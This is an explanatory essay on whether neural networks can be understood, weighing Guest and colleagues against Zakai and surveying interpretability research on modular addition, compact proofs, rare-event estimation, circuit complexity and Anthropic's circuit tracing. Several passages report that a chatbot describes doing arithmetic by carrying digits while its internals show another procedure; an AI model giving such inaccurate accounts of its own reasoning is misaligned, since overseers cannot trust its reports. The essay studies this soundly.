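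People who call neural networks black boxes often point out how much the networks surprise their makers. Guest and colleagues answer that all computational systems, from pendulums to databases, behave in ways that nobody can predict or control, and no physicist concludes from watching a double pendulum that its workings are unknown. This is the best part of their case, and it seems right. Forecasts of a double pendulum fail within seconds, but people can still say a lot about how it moves, so surprise alone doesn't show a lack of understanding.

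They think so many people get this wrong because "understanding" is not a technical term in these claims, and because the word helps to sell AI by making it look mysterious. One of their examples, as Zakai quotes them, is a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, which describes "powerful digital minds" that not even their creators can understand. AI companies say similar things. IBM quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, as writing that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". According to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Amodei's April 2025 essay called for more work on mechanistic interpretability, and he hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. An AI company may well benefit from seeming mysterious, but that doesn't affect whether Amodei's statement is true.

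Zakai shares some of the irritation. He agrees that "nobody knows how networks work, so they might be conscious" is an unsound argument. But he thinks the mistake is in the inference, and that scientists who say they don't know how networks work are being accurate.

The third item on Guest and colleagues' list is weaker for a chatbot than for a calculator. Anyone can write down the function a calculator has to compute, but nobody can write down the function that maps any piece of text to its likely continuation. Developers have only examples of that function, taken from text people wrote. The network also only approximates the function, so even a complete description of the target would not show where the network's output differs from it.

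### From one unit to three

Guest and colleagues also compare neural networks with logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the chance that something happens:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − μ)/s))

Logistic regression can model a student's chance of passing an exam after x hours of preparation as 1/(1 + e^(−(x − μ)/s)). If μ is 10 and s is 2, a student who studies for 10 hours has a 50 percent chance of passing, and one who studies for 12 hours has a 73 percent chance. Statisticians understand this formula thoroughly. A Carnegie Mellon University lecture treats logistic regression itself as a small neural network. It describes the formula as a crude caricature of a nerve cell, which gave people the idea of wiring many such units together.

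Guest and colleagues, in a passage that Zakai quotes, ask what is different about hundreds or thousands of units if experts understand one. They also ask whether understanding one unit doesn't already mean understanding more than one.

A small example shows what is different. Take two inputs, each 0 or 1, and ask for an output above one half when exactly one of them is 1. (This is the test that Rule 90 applies to a cell's two neighbours.) A single unit multiplies the inputs by weights w₁ and w₂, adds a constant b, and puts the total through the logistic curve, which gives more than one half only if the total is positive. The four possible inputs therefore require

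b < 0,  w₁ + b > 0,  w₂ + b > 0,  w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding the first and last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, so no choice of weights works. Three units can do it, though. The first responds if at least one input is 1, the second if both are, and the third if the first responds and the second doesn't.

Guest and colleagues are right that adding a second or third unit introduces nothing mysterious. Even so, someone who understood one unit perfectly would have to look at the wiring to find out what the three do together. This takes a minute with three units, but nobody has managed it for a whole network with 100 billion weights.

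Zakai goes further, arguing that a large enough network, run in a loop, can carry out any procedure that a computer can. On this view, learning that a chatbot consists of simple units reveals about as much as learning that a laptop consists of transistors. The mathematics is sound, but it shows only what networks could do. Rule 110 can also carry out any calculation, yet it does nothing when started from an all-white row. Zakai accepts that nobody knows whether training uses all this power, and counts that as another thing people don't understand about networks.

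### Between the task and the arithmetic

The neuroscientist David Marr described information-processing systems at three levels. The computational level is the task the system performs. The algorithmic level, in the middle, is the procedure it uses, including how it represents information. The implementation level is the physical machinery, or in software the code and the chip.

| Level | An older chess program | A language model completing "73+37=" |
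|---|---|---|
| **Computational** | Choose a move that helps to win | Produce the text that should come next |
| **Algorithmic** | Look up stored positions, or calculate some number of moves ahead | Recall the sum, carry digits, or do something else |
| **Implementation** | Program code running on a processor | Multiplying and adding weights |

Zakai's example is an older kind of chess program, in which people wrote every line. Suppose someone has bet money on beating it. If they know that the program calculates only three moves ahead, they can prepare a threat that takes four moves to appear. If they know that it only repeats moves from a stored list of positions, they can play something odd to reach a position that isn't on the list. Even a player with the full source code would search it for facts like these. Knowing that the program tries to win doesn't help, and neither does physical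 access to the computer.

When developers train a network to play chess, they provide positions and good moves. They don't specify whether it should calculate ahead, or how far, so somebody has to find out afterwards what the network learned to do.

The procedure a network uses can be surprising. Gyges describes research on how language models add whole numbers. They appear to turn each number into a position on a circle or a helix, and then add by making one rotation after the other. On a dial with ten positions, for example, 3 is three tenths of a turn and 7 is seven tenths, so together they make a full turn and end at 0, the last digit of 73 + 37. (The other digits need more than this one dial.) Yet a chatbot that is asked how it got the answer typically describes carrying the 1, as in school. Both procedures give the same sum, so nobody could have worked out which one the network uses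 from the task or the answer.

Describing a chatbot as a machine for multiplying matrices or as a next-word predictor covers only one row of the table, the bottom and the top respectively. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the term "Re-description Fallacy" for treating either description as settling a question about causal mechanisms. To find a mechanism, researchers alter one suspected part at a time and see what changes.

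Guest and colleagues can reply that people never know every detail of a machine they understand. Zakai grants this, and says that knowing the top and bottom levels is a fundamental kind of understanding. But he thinks understanding comes in degrees, and that a player who has found the program's search depth understands the program better than one who hasn't.

### What Maxwell learned about air

Zakai also accepts that people understand a double pendulum, but doubts it is the best comparison for billions of weights. He prefers statistical mechanics, the theory of how large collections of particles behave. Physicists already knew the laws that govern each particle, but they still learned something new from the theory.

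An early result shows what he means. In 1860 James Clerk Maxwell treated a gas as a crowd of colliding balls and worked out its viscosity. In modern notation,

μ ≈ ⅓ ρ v ℓ

where ρ is the density, v the average speed of the molecules and ℓ the average distance a molecule travels between collisions. If half the gas is pumped out, half as many molecules carry momentum from a fast layer to a slow one. But each of them travels twice as far before it hits another, so the viscosity stays the same. Maxwell found it startling that thin air should be as sticky as thick air. His own experiments later confirmed it, except in gases so thin that molecules mostly hit the walls.

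Before 1860, physicists had no doubts about how a single collision worked, but Maxwell drew a consequence from it that nobody had drawn before. Guest and colleagues could fairly say that physicists had understood colliding balls all along, but not that they had already understood gases.

### Built or grown

One might object that people make networks but didn't make gases. Guest and colleagues rely heavily on this difference, arguing that we know a network's structure because "we designed and built" it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) claim the opposite, writing in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that neural networks "aren't built; they're grown."

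Each description fits a different part of the network. Engineers choose the layers and the training rule, and gradient descent sets the weights. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording made the same distinction in their 2019 paper *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* They pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but that the trained network has millions of weights and is much harder to understand than the code. They suspected that brains are similar, and recommended that neuroscientists pay more attention to how brains develop and learn.

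But even a machine that people built in the ordinary way can hold surprises for them. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* compares neural networks with early steam engines, which people built and ran long before anyone had the science of thermodynamics. Their builders knew every valve and what the engine was for. In 1824 Sadi Carnot argued that the temperatures an engine works between limit how much work it can get from heat, whatever its design. Later physicists gave the limit as

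1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. Between boiling water at 373 kelvin and surroundings at 293, no engine can turn more than about 21 percent of the heat into work. An engineer could not have read this off the plans.

Similarly, the program that builds a chess endgame table is short and completely clear, yet grandmasters can't correctly play some of the endings it solves. Guest and colleagues' premise that designing something means understanding it holds for the parts the designer chose, but not automatically for everything that follows from those choices.

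Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat trained networks much as natural scientists treat organisms. They call interpretability "The Strange Science" because it applies the methods of natural science to artificial things. Anyone with the weights has every formal fact about the network but still lacks an explanation. They define mechanistic interpretability by four properties of the explanations it seeks. An explanation must concern the network itself, refer to things that really exist inside it, describe how one step causes the next, and be falsifiable by experiment. The claim that a network "wants to win" meets none of these conditions very well, but the claim that it "calculates three moves ahead" could meet all four.

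They also argue that one can say precisely how well an explanation fits a network. In the addition example, the explanation that the network carries digits predicts every correct answer but doesn't match what happens between the input and the output.

All this depends on what they call the Explanatory View Hypothesis, the claim that trained networks contain explanations that people can extract and understand. This is a substantial assumption, and Gyges doubts it will always hold.

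### Explanations as large as the network

Gyges expects networks to become harder to explain as they improve. He thinks that if training optimised a system perfectly, with nothing wasted, the only correct explanation of anything it did would be the entire system. If that system were also very large, nobody could understand it.

A 2022 essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic researchers publish interpretability work, takes a more hopeful view, comparing neural networks to computer programs. A program can respond to an enormous number of possible inputs, but its code is finite, and people can study the code instead of the inputs. A network's weights are also a finite description. There may be hundreds of billions of them, but a compiled operating system is very large too, and people often manage to understand such programs eventually.

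The comparison between a neural network and an operating system is limited. People write an operating system in separate pieces with separate jobs, and someone who takes apart the compiled version can look for those pieces. Gradient descent does not require a network to divide its jobs this way, so a trained network may not have such pieces to find.

Gyges's argument also has gaps. Today's networks contain some waste, since developers routinely store each weight in a quarter of the usual space with only a small loss in quality, though a network with 100 billion weights would still take up 50 gigabytes. Even if the whole network could not be shortened, one particular answer might have a short explanation, because most of the network may have little to do with that answer. An explanation also doesn't need to reproduce every detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld found simple rules for blocks of cells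 in automata whose individual cells looked unpredictable.

AI Frontiers' article draws a different lesson from complexity. It points out that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and suggests that explaining a network by taking it apart into simple mechanisms may be equally misguided. This is a good reason not to start from single weights, but a weaker objection to Marr's middle level, which already leaves out most of the machinery. At that level, for example, a chess program can be described as looking three moves ahead, with no mention of transistors.

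### Pointed things and wet noses

Networks may seem opaque partly because people expect them to use human concepts. A post in Communications of the ACM describes a hypothetical network that recognises dogs. People are puzzled when nothing in it corresponds to a wet nose, ears or fur, and the post questions why anything should. This warning is useful, but an unfamiliar concept can still have a description, and finding it removes part of the puzzle.

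In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an AI startup, argued that this happens much more often than people had thought. One of his examples is a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken such neurons as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata thinks this one responds to pointed things. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's muzzle or a snail's shell.

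He then turned to GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. In a 2023 project at OpenAI, he could interpret 1.7 percent of them. With newer AI tools, he now estimates that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. His preliminary figure for Qwen3-32B, a larger open model, is close to 90 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. That figure counts "neuron poles", apparently because a neuron can respond in two opposite directions, each with its own meaning.

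With a sample of 500, the margin of error on a share of 70 percent is about four points either way, so sampling error can't explain the jump from 1.7 percent. The essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron might explain some of it. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but said the definition is too loose. IBTimes UK reports that several of the examples still look mixed to him. "Pointed things" is a broad label, and a broad enough label will fit almost any list.

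Nanda also worries about what neurons do in combination. According to Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed things could be part of a dangerous plan when it is active alongside one for socks. Someone could know the meaning of every neuron in a chess network and still not know how many moves ahead it calculates. If Cammarata's figures hold up, people would have a better list of a network's parts but would still have to work out the procedure it follows.

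### Data or procedure

Guest and colleagues accept that something inside a network is unknown, but they think it is the data the network has stored or compressed, not how the network works. In a passage that Zakai quotes, they say that databases and neural networks "exclusively house data". *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* attributes recent progress to the amount of data, which grew from 9,000 data points in 1988 to 14 million images in 2018 and practically everything on the internet by 2025.

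A reader on an Italian mailing list objected that a database can search a billion records in a moment, whereas a network's weights result from billions of billions of operations. He thought large networks are perfectly comprehensible but nobody can reproduce one at home. His objection is about computational intractability, and Guest and colleagues could accept it without changing their view.

Zakai's objection is more serious. A network is much smaller than the text it learned from, so it must compress that text, which it could do in many ways. For example, a chess program that scores positions by giving three points for a knight and five for a rook has compressed a great many games into a few numbers, but it gives the same score to any two positions with the same pieces, wherever the pieces stand. How a network compresses its data therefore determines what it will do with inputs that were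 not in its training data.

If a network with 100 billion weights can add any two six-digit numbers, it can't simply be looking up the answers, because they wouldn't fit in its weights. There are about 8.1 × 10¹¹ ways to pair two six-digit numbers, and each sum takes 21 bits to store, so a table of all the sums would take 1.7 × 10¹³ bits. At two bytes each, the weights take up 1.6 × 10¹² bits, less than a tenth as much. The network has to use some rule, even if one prefers to call the rule compressed data.

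Zakai concludes that the two views are equivalent, because any description in terms of compression can be restated in terms of algorithms. That may be too generous to Guest and colleagues, who also say that neural networks can "only but provide correlations". A procedure that adds numbers it has never seen does more than provide correlations, in any ordinary sense of the word. Zakai also describes a chatbot that correctly summarised a story about an invented character called Crevyzik, although the name was surely not in its training data. This is weaker evidence than addition, since a network might summarise the story using a loose pattern for sentences about people. Zakai himself says that researchers still dispute how language models handle grammar.

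### Understanding the world through a network

Whether a network's predictions help people understand the world is a separate question from whether people understand the network. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a network may make predictions from observations without any explicit theory of what lies behind them. It holds that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for deep scientific understanding. Weather-forecasting networks, for example, outperform physics-based models on most measures without explaining the weather any better.

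Researchers can understand a network without understanding the phenomenon it models, or vice versa. Suppose a network learns to detect skin cancer from photographs, and researchers discover that it relies on rulers in the photographs, because doctors tend to put one next to a suspicious mole. They now understand the network quite well but have learned nothing about cancer. Conversely, a biologist can use a protein shape predicted by a network to work out how a drug binds, without knowing how the network arrived at the shape.

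The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that in cases like these, a lack of independent evidence connecting the model with the thing it models is a bigger obstacle to understanding than opacity. The ruler example fits her view, because that network's fault lies in its connection to the disease, and a completely transparent network could have the same fault.

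Understanding what a neural network has learned sometimes helps people understand the subject it was trained on. Lisa Schut and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, and used them to teach four grandmasters, who then did better on positions that illustrated those concepts.

### A question on which the two sides should differ

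Zakai agrees with Guest and colleagues that engineers know a network's structure, purpose and training objective, and that unpredictable behaviour doesn't prove a lack of understanding. If Guest and colleagues use "understand" for this much knowledge, while Zakai reserves full understanding for people who also know the procedure, they mean different things by the word, and no experiment will show which use is correct.

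They do disagree about whether anything besides the stored data remains to be discovered, and that is a question about networks. Two teams could be asked to predict which chess positions a network will misplay, without running it on them. Both teams would have the code, the training games and the objective, and the second would also have an analysis of what the trained weights do. If Zakai is right, the second team should do better, because it may have learned how far ahead the network calculates. If only the data is unknown, the analysis should add little, since both teams already have the data.

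Guest and colleagues have not committed to this prediction, and they might object that the analysis merely recovers which parts of the data the network kept. However, networks can learn different procedures from the same data. Zhao and colleagues' small networks all had the same training data, yet only some learned to add longer numbers.

That result supports Zakai's view of what is unknown, but it doesn't show that anyone can read the difference from the weights. Baherwani and colleagues came closer by copying attention patterns into an earlier version of a model, which gave it most of a new ability. But for most networks, researchers have no independent record of the procedure to check their analysis against, so the second team could have a convincing explanation that is wrong.

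## What happened when researchers tried to explain fully known systems

One way to check a method of analysis is to use it on a machine whose design people already know. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the standard methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a processor that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. They treated the chip like an animal's brain and asked whether these methods would lead them to the design that computer science undergraduates learn.

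### Donkey Kong transistors

Other researchers had already removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. They used this map to build a simulator that gives the voltage on every wire and can start real games. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on it, so they had complete data and could do any experiment they liked.

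Neuroscientists often study a part of the brain by seeing what goes wrong when it is damaged. Jonas and Kording did the same to each transistor in turn, jamming it in the "on" position and checking whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Jamming any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games, 186 stopped only one, and the rest, slightly more than 1,560, made no difference.

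A transistor does a much simpler job than running Donkey Kong, such as helping to carry a digit in a sum, so it would be wrong to conclude that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors. Suppose that jamming one transistor makes the chip always carry a 1 out of the lowest binary digit. The sum 1 + 1 is still 2, because it needs that carry anyway, but 2 + 1 becomes 5. A game that only adds odd numbers together while it starts up will run normally, and a game that has to work out 2 + 1 may crash. Jamming the transistor therefore shows which sums a game uses, but very little about what the transistor does.

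Looking for correlations worked no better. Some transistors switched on most often after the game had drawn a pixel of a particular brightness, much as some cells in the visual system respond to particular sights. Jonas and Kording picked out five of these transistors, but they knew from the chip's design that none had a direct role in setting brightness. Activity averaged over patches of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation. A method that tests whether past activity in one region helps predict later activity in another found some real connections and missed others.

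The most successful analysis reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. One followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both are real parts of the design, but knowing that a chip has a clock explains very little about how it adds numbers.

The chip is a hierarchy in which transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders form part of an arithmetic unit. The methods mostly looked for links between single parts and whole games, but each game used many kinds of computation at once. Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more by controlling which instructions the chip was running, or by knowing in advance that chips contain adders and looking for one. They simulated only the games starting up, and they accept that a brain differs from a processor in many ways. Still, neither missing data nor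 a lack of computing power can explain why the methods failed.

### Adding on a circle

Interpretability researchers have done better with a small neural network whose procedure nobody had designed. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a network to add modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. For example, 100 + 50 goes once around the clock and ends at 37. The network was trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums and learned to do nearly all the others.

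The network begins by turning each input number into a list of 128 values. The researchers noticed that these values rise and fall in regular waves as the input goes from 0 to 112. A wave that repeats k times over that range amounts to placing the numbers around a circle, with the number a at an angle of

360° × k × a / 113

The network they studied most closely relied on five waves, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At k = 14, the number 100 goes around the circle 12 times and stops at 140.2 degrees, and 50 stops at 70.1 degrees. The two angles add up to 210.3 degrees, which is also the angle for 37.

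The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle, not the angle itself, so it has to combine them with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

For 100 and 50, this is (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940), or −0.864, the cosine of 210.3 degrees. A similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between the answer's angle and 210.3 degrees.

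The right answer, 37, gets the maximum score of 1 on every wave. But at k = 14 the number 45 is only about 3 degrees away and scores 0.998, so a small error could easily make the network output 45 instead. The other waves prevent this. At k = 35, for example, 45 is almost opposite 37 and scores −0.990. If all five waves counted equally, 37 would score 5 in total and 45 about 1.4.

To test this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's calculation. Removing any one of the five waves from the output made the network noticeably worse. When they removed everything except the five waves, its loss fell by 70 percent, so the rest had been slightly harmful. When they replaced the activity of 433 of the network's 512 neurons with the simple formulas their account predicted, the loss rose by 3 percent and the accuracy did not change.

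This is much stronger evidence than the lesions on the chip, because the researchers had proposed a specific procedure and could predict which changes would do damage. They could also explain grokking, in which a network first memorises its examples and only much later, here after about 10,000 passes through them, suddenly begins to get new sums right. The team measured how well the five waves alone would do at each stage of training, and found that the circular procedure had been growing steadily for thousands of passes before the jump. The jump came when training removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the procedure.

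But the team could not predict when the jump would come. The analysis also took a lot of manual work, on a task with a neat mathematical structure. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that networks trained on modular multiplication have a different pattern of waves, and that exact analysis would be difficult for other operations because not all of them have a known formula to look for.

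### Pizzas and clocks

Later in 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that changing the training settings could lead a network to add by a second procedure, which they called the pizza, as opposed to the clock that Nanda's team had found. A pizza network takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. For 100 and 50 at k = 14, the direction of this point is 105.1 degrees, and doubling the unrounded angle gives 210.3 degrees again. When the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, however, the halfway point lies close to the centre, so its direction is hard to read. A pizza network therefore gives a less confident answer for some pairs of numbers than for others, unlike a clock network.

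Whether these count as different procedures depends on how much detail the description includes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of one more abstract algorithm, in which several waves each narrow down the answer. That seems reasonable, just as two people can both do long division but lay out the working differently. But predicting which sums a particular network is most likely to get wrong requires the more detailed account.

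*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains where the waves come from in a simpler two-layer network. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of waves, and during training a wave that began with an advantage grows faster and crowds out the rest. The general method is therefore predictable, but the particular waves depend on the random starting mixture.

Networks that combine other mathematical objects have been harder to explain. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the account to operations such as performing one reshuffling of a list after another. Dashiell Stander and colleagues later studied networks trained on the same kind of task and explained them differently. Both teams supported their accounts with experiments, so more experiments of the same sort were unlikely to settle which was more complete.

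### Shorter proofs

If a short description that is quick to use is a sign of understanding, the computation it saves should be a measure of understanding. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured this by turning explanations into proofs. They trained 151 small networks to find the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer could run a network on all of them. On average, the networks were right 99.92 percent of the time.

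Running every input proves exactly how accurate a network is but requires no understanding of it. To find a shorter proof, the researchers first worked out what the networks do. Their attention mechanism sets how much weight each input number has in the output. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is smaller by one. If the inputs are 63, 60, 12 and 5, nearly 98 percent of the weight goes to 63. The network then copies the number with the most weight to the output.

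With this knowledge, the team could prove that a network handles many inputs correctly without running it on them. For example, they showed that checking only inputs with at most three different numbers was enough to cover all inputs. With a more detailed explanation, they could skip most of these too and check only the worst case among numbers well below the largest.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
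|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the rule that larger numbers get more weight | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The third takes 16 times less than the second, but lowers the guarantee by another 30 points. The networks are just as accurate, so this drop measures how far the explanation falls short of what they really do. Among proofs of the same kind, Gross and colleagues found better guarantees for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. They failed to shorten the part of the proof about copying, and suspected this was because they didn't fully understand how the networks copy.

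A proof has to allow for the worst case in anything the explanation leaves out. Suppose an explanation ignores 10,000 small effects, each of which could change a score by 0.001 in either direction. If the effects are unrelated, they will mostly cancel, and the total will typically be about 0.1. But the proof has to allow for a total of 10 unless someone can prove that they cancel. When the team tried to simplify several parts of the calculation at once, the worst-case errors added up in this way and made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors cancel. If so, even the best explanation a person could give might not lead to a useful proof.

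A proof is a stricter test of an explanation than removing parts and seeing what happens. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out, researchers can use proofs to grade explanations found by any method. Wilson Wu and colleagues tried this on two rival explanations of networks that combine reshufflings, and could not get a meaningful guarantee from either. They then found structure that both explanations had missed. Their fuller account guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks, in about a third of the time it would take to run every input. It did not provide that guarantee for the other networks.

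### Estimating an average without running the network

The proofs of Gross and colleagues start from explanations that people can follow. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded their work, no longer requires this. Its *Competing with sampling* allows an explanation to be as large as the network and just as hard for a person to read, as long as an algorithm can use it. The algorithm has to estimate the network's average output from its weights and the explanation, and should do so at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs for the same amount of computation.

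A single artificial neuron shows how this is possible. Suppose it replaces negative inputs with zero, and its inputs follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone can use calculus to work out that its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating that average to within 0.001 by sampling would take about 340,000 random inputs.

In a network with many layers, the algorithm works out the averages, the spread and some of the correlations of the values in one layer, then uses them to estimate the same quantities for the next. This is difficult because the values stop following a bell curve after the first layer, and the algorithm has to track how far they depart from it.

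The group wants estimates based on reasons. In one of its examples, an explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the algorithm runs the network on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. A pollster would conclude that the average is close to 1. If there are a million possible inputs, the group's algorithm should instead answer 0.0001, counting the hundred 1s and keeping the estimate of 0 for the rest, because it has been given no reason to treat the other inputs as similar. This counterintuitive rule forces researchers to find out why the network keeps giving 1.

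The approach could be most useful for rare events. Suppose a network does something catastrophic only if three conditions hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Someone could estimate the three conditions' chances with a few million runs, whereas finding one catastrophe by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

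During 2025 the group reported algorithms that matched sampling on some purely mathematical problems, and it believed it had one for networks with random weights. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* later gave fuller results. In theory, the algorithm beats sampling by a factor equal to the number of neurons in each layer, if the layers are wide enough. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions beat sampling across a roughly ten-million-fold range of computing budgets. Sometimes they matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the operations. They could also estimate some probabilities a hundred times too small for sampling to detect, with an error of under 30 percent.

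These networks had not been trained, though, so they had not learned to do anything. The algorithm ignores large or unusual correlations. This works for random weights because they rarely produce such correlations, but training can produce them. The Alignment Research Center hopes to include these correlations in an explanation built up during training, but has not yet shown that this works. The algorithm also often took longer to run than sampling, because nobody had adapted it to the hardware.

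The evidence from trained language models is weaker. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, described tests in which the team estimated how often models with one to four layers would produce a very unlikely token. The best method searched for inputs that lead to the token and then corrected for having searched. It did much better than plain sampling but still required running the model many times. In *Returning to ARC*, the group's executive director calls its plan to explain networks in this way "an ambitious bet".

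### The smallest circuit

An explanation can save computation only after someone has found it. Many researchers start by looking for a circuit, a small part of a network that is enough to produce some behaviour. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked how much computation this search requires.

The simplest version of the problem is to determine whether a given network has a set of 20 neurons that would produce the same output for a single input with all the others switched off. Testing one set takes only one run, but a network with 1,000 neurons has about 3 × 10⁴¹ such sets. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is intractable in the worst case, which means no method can solve it quickly for every network unless a very widely held belief in computer science is wrong.

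If the circuit has to agree with the network on every input, the problem is even harder, because testing one candidate circuit could mean trying all the inputs. Settling for a circuit that is nearly the smallest doesn't generally help. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, had already proved that one task of this kind can't be solved approximately either. Many of the problems also stay hard when a feature of the network or the circuit, such as its number of layers, is small.

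These results also bear on Guest and colleagues' question of what is different about many units if experts understand one. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) considers the smallest number of yes-or-no inputs that would have to change to reverse a decision. For a single unit, this number is easy to find. One ranks the inputs by how far changing each would move the total towards the opposite decision, then changes them in that order until the decision flips. For a network with several layers, the problem is intractable in the worst case.

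Adolfi and colleagues also found easier problems that are still useful to solve. One is to find a working circuit that contains at least one neuron it needs. A researcher can put the neurons in any order and switch off the first half. If the network's output stays the same, the researcher switches off more, and if it changes, switches some back on. Halving the range each time leads to a point where switching off one more neuron changes the output. With 1,000 neurons, this takes about ten runs of the network. The remaining circuit may be very large, but it contains a neuron known to matter.

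Worst-case proofs leave open whether circuits in ordinary trained networks are hard to find. The proofs usually rely on specially constructed networks whose weights encode a difficult puzzle, and training may or may not produce anything like them. People also rarely need the smallest circuit. Nanda and colleagues found the circular procedure by noticing waves in the weights, without searching through sets of neurons. The proofs rule out methods that are both fast and correct for every network, but they still allow other methods that come with guarantees, such as those in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

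### A quarter of the prompts

In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which trace how a language model, mainly the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, gets from a prompt to an answer. Single neurons in such models often respond to several unrelated things, so the team trained a substitute for part of the model. The substitute has 30 million features, each meant to represent one idea, and only a few are active at a time. For a given prompt, the team could then graph which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

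For example, they asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To test this, the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This suggests that the model had worked out the state as a separate step rather than simply memorising the answer.

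The model added 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other determined that its last digit must be 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, its reply described carrying the 1. Gyges wrote about this mismatch between how a chatbot does arithmetic and how it describes doing it.

The team said that their graphs gave them what they judged to be satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples were successes. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only part of the calculation. They leave out the step that sets how much weight each earlier word gets, which can be the most important one. The substitute model also makes mistakes. The team developed the method on a smaller model, and the substitute for that model, run on its own, chose the same next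 token as the original only about half the time. It took a person a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words.

Researchers have since explained a few skills more thoroughly. In October 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in text with lines of a fixed length. The model represents the number of characters so far as a position along a curve, and attention compares this with another curve for the line length to calculate how much room is left. This resembles the circle in the network that adds modulo 113. A month later, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make models that are easier to explain by training small language models with nearly all of the weights set to zero. The circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Such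 models take far more computation to train, so the method is not yet practical for building chatbots.

Cammarata's 2026 figures cover single neurons, not how neurons work together. Baherwani and colleagues tested part of a procedure the same year, but only in small models doing simple tasks.

Some researchers doubt that complete explanations are a sensible goal. In 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind tested whether features like Anthropic's would help detect harmful requests, and found that a much simpler method worked better. Late that year, the team said it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and would focus on problems where it could measure whether interpretability helped. This was a decision about how to spend researchers' time and doesn't show that complete explanations are impossible. But nobody appears to have used an explanation of a commercial chatbot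 to prove how accurate the chatbot is, or to estimate its behaviour better than by running it.
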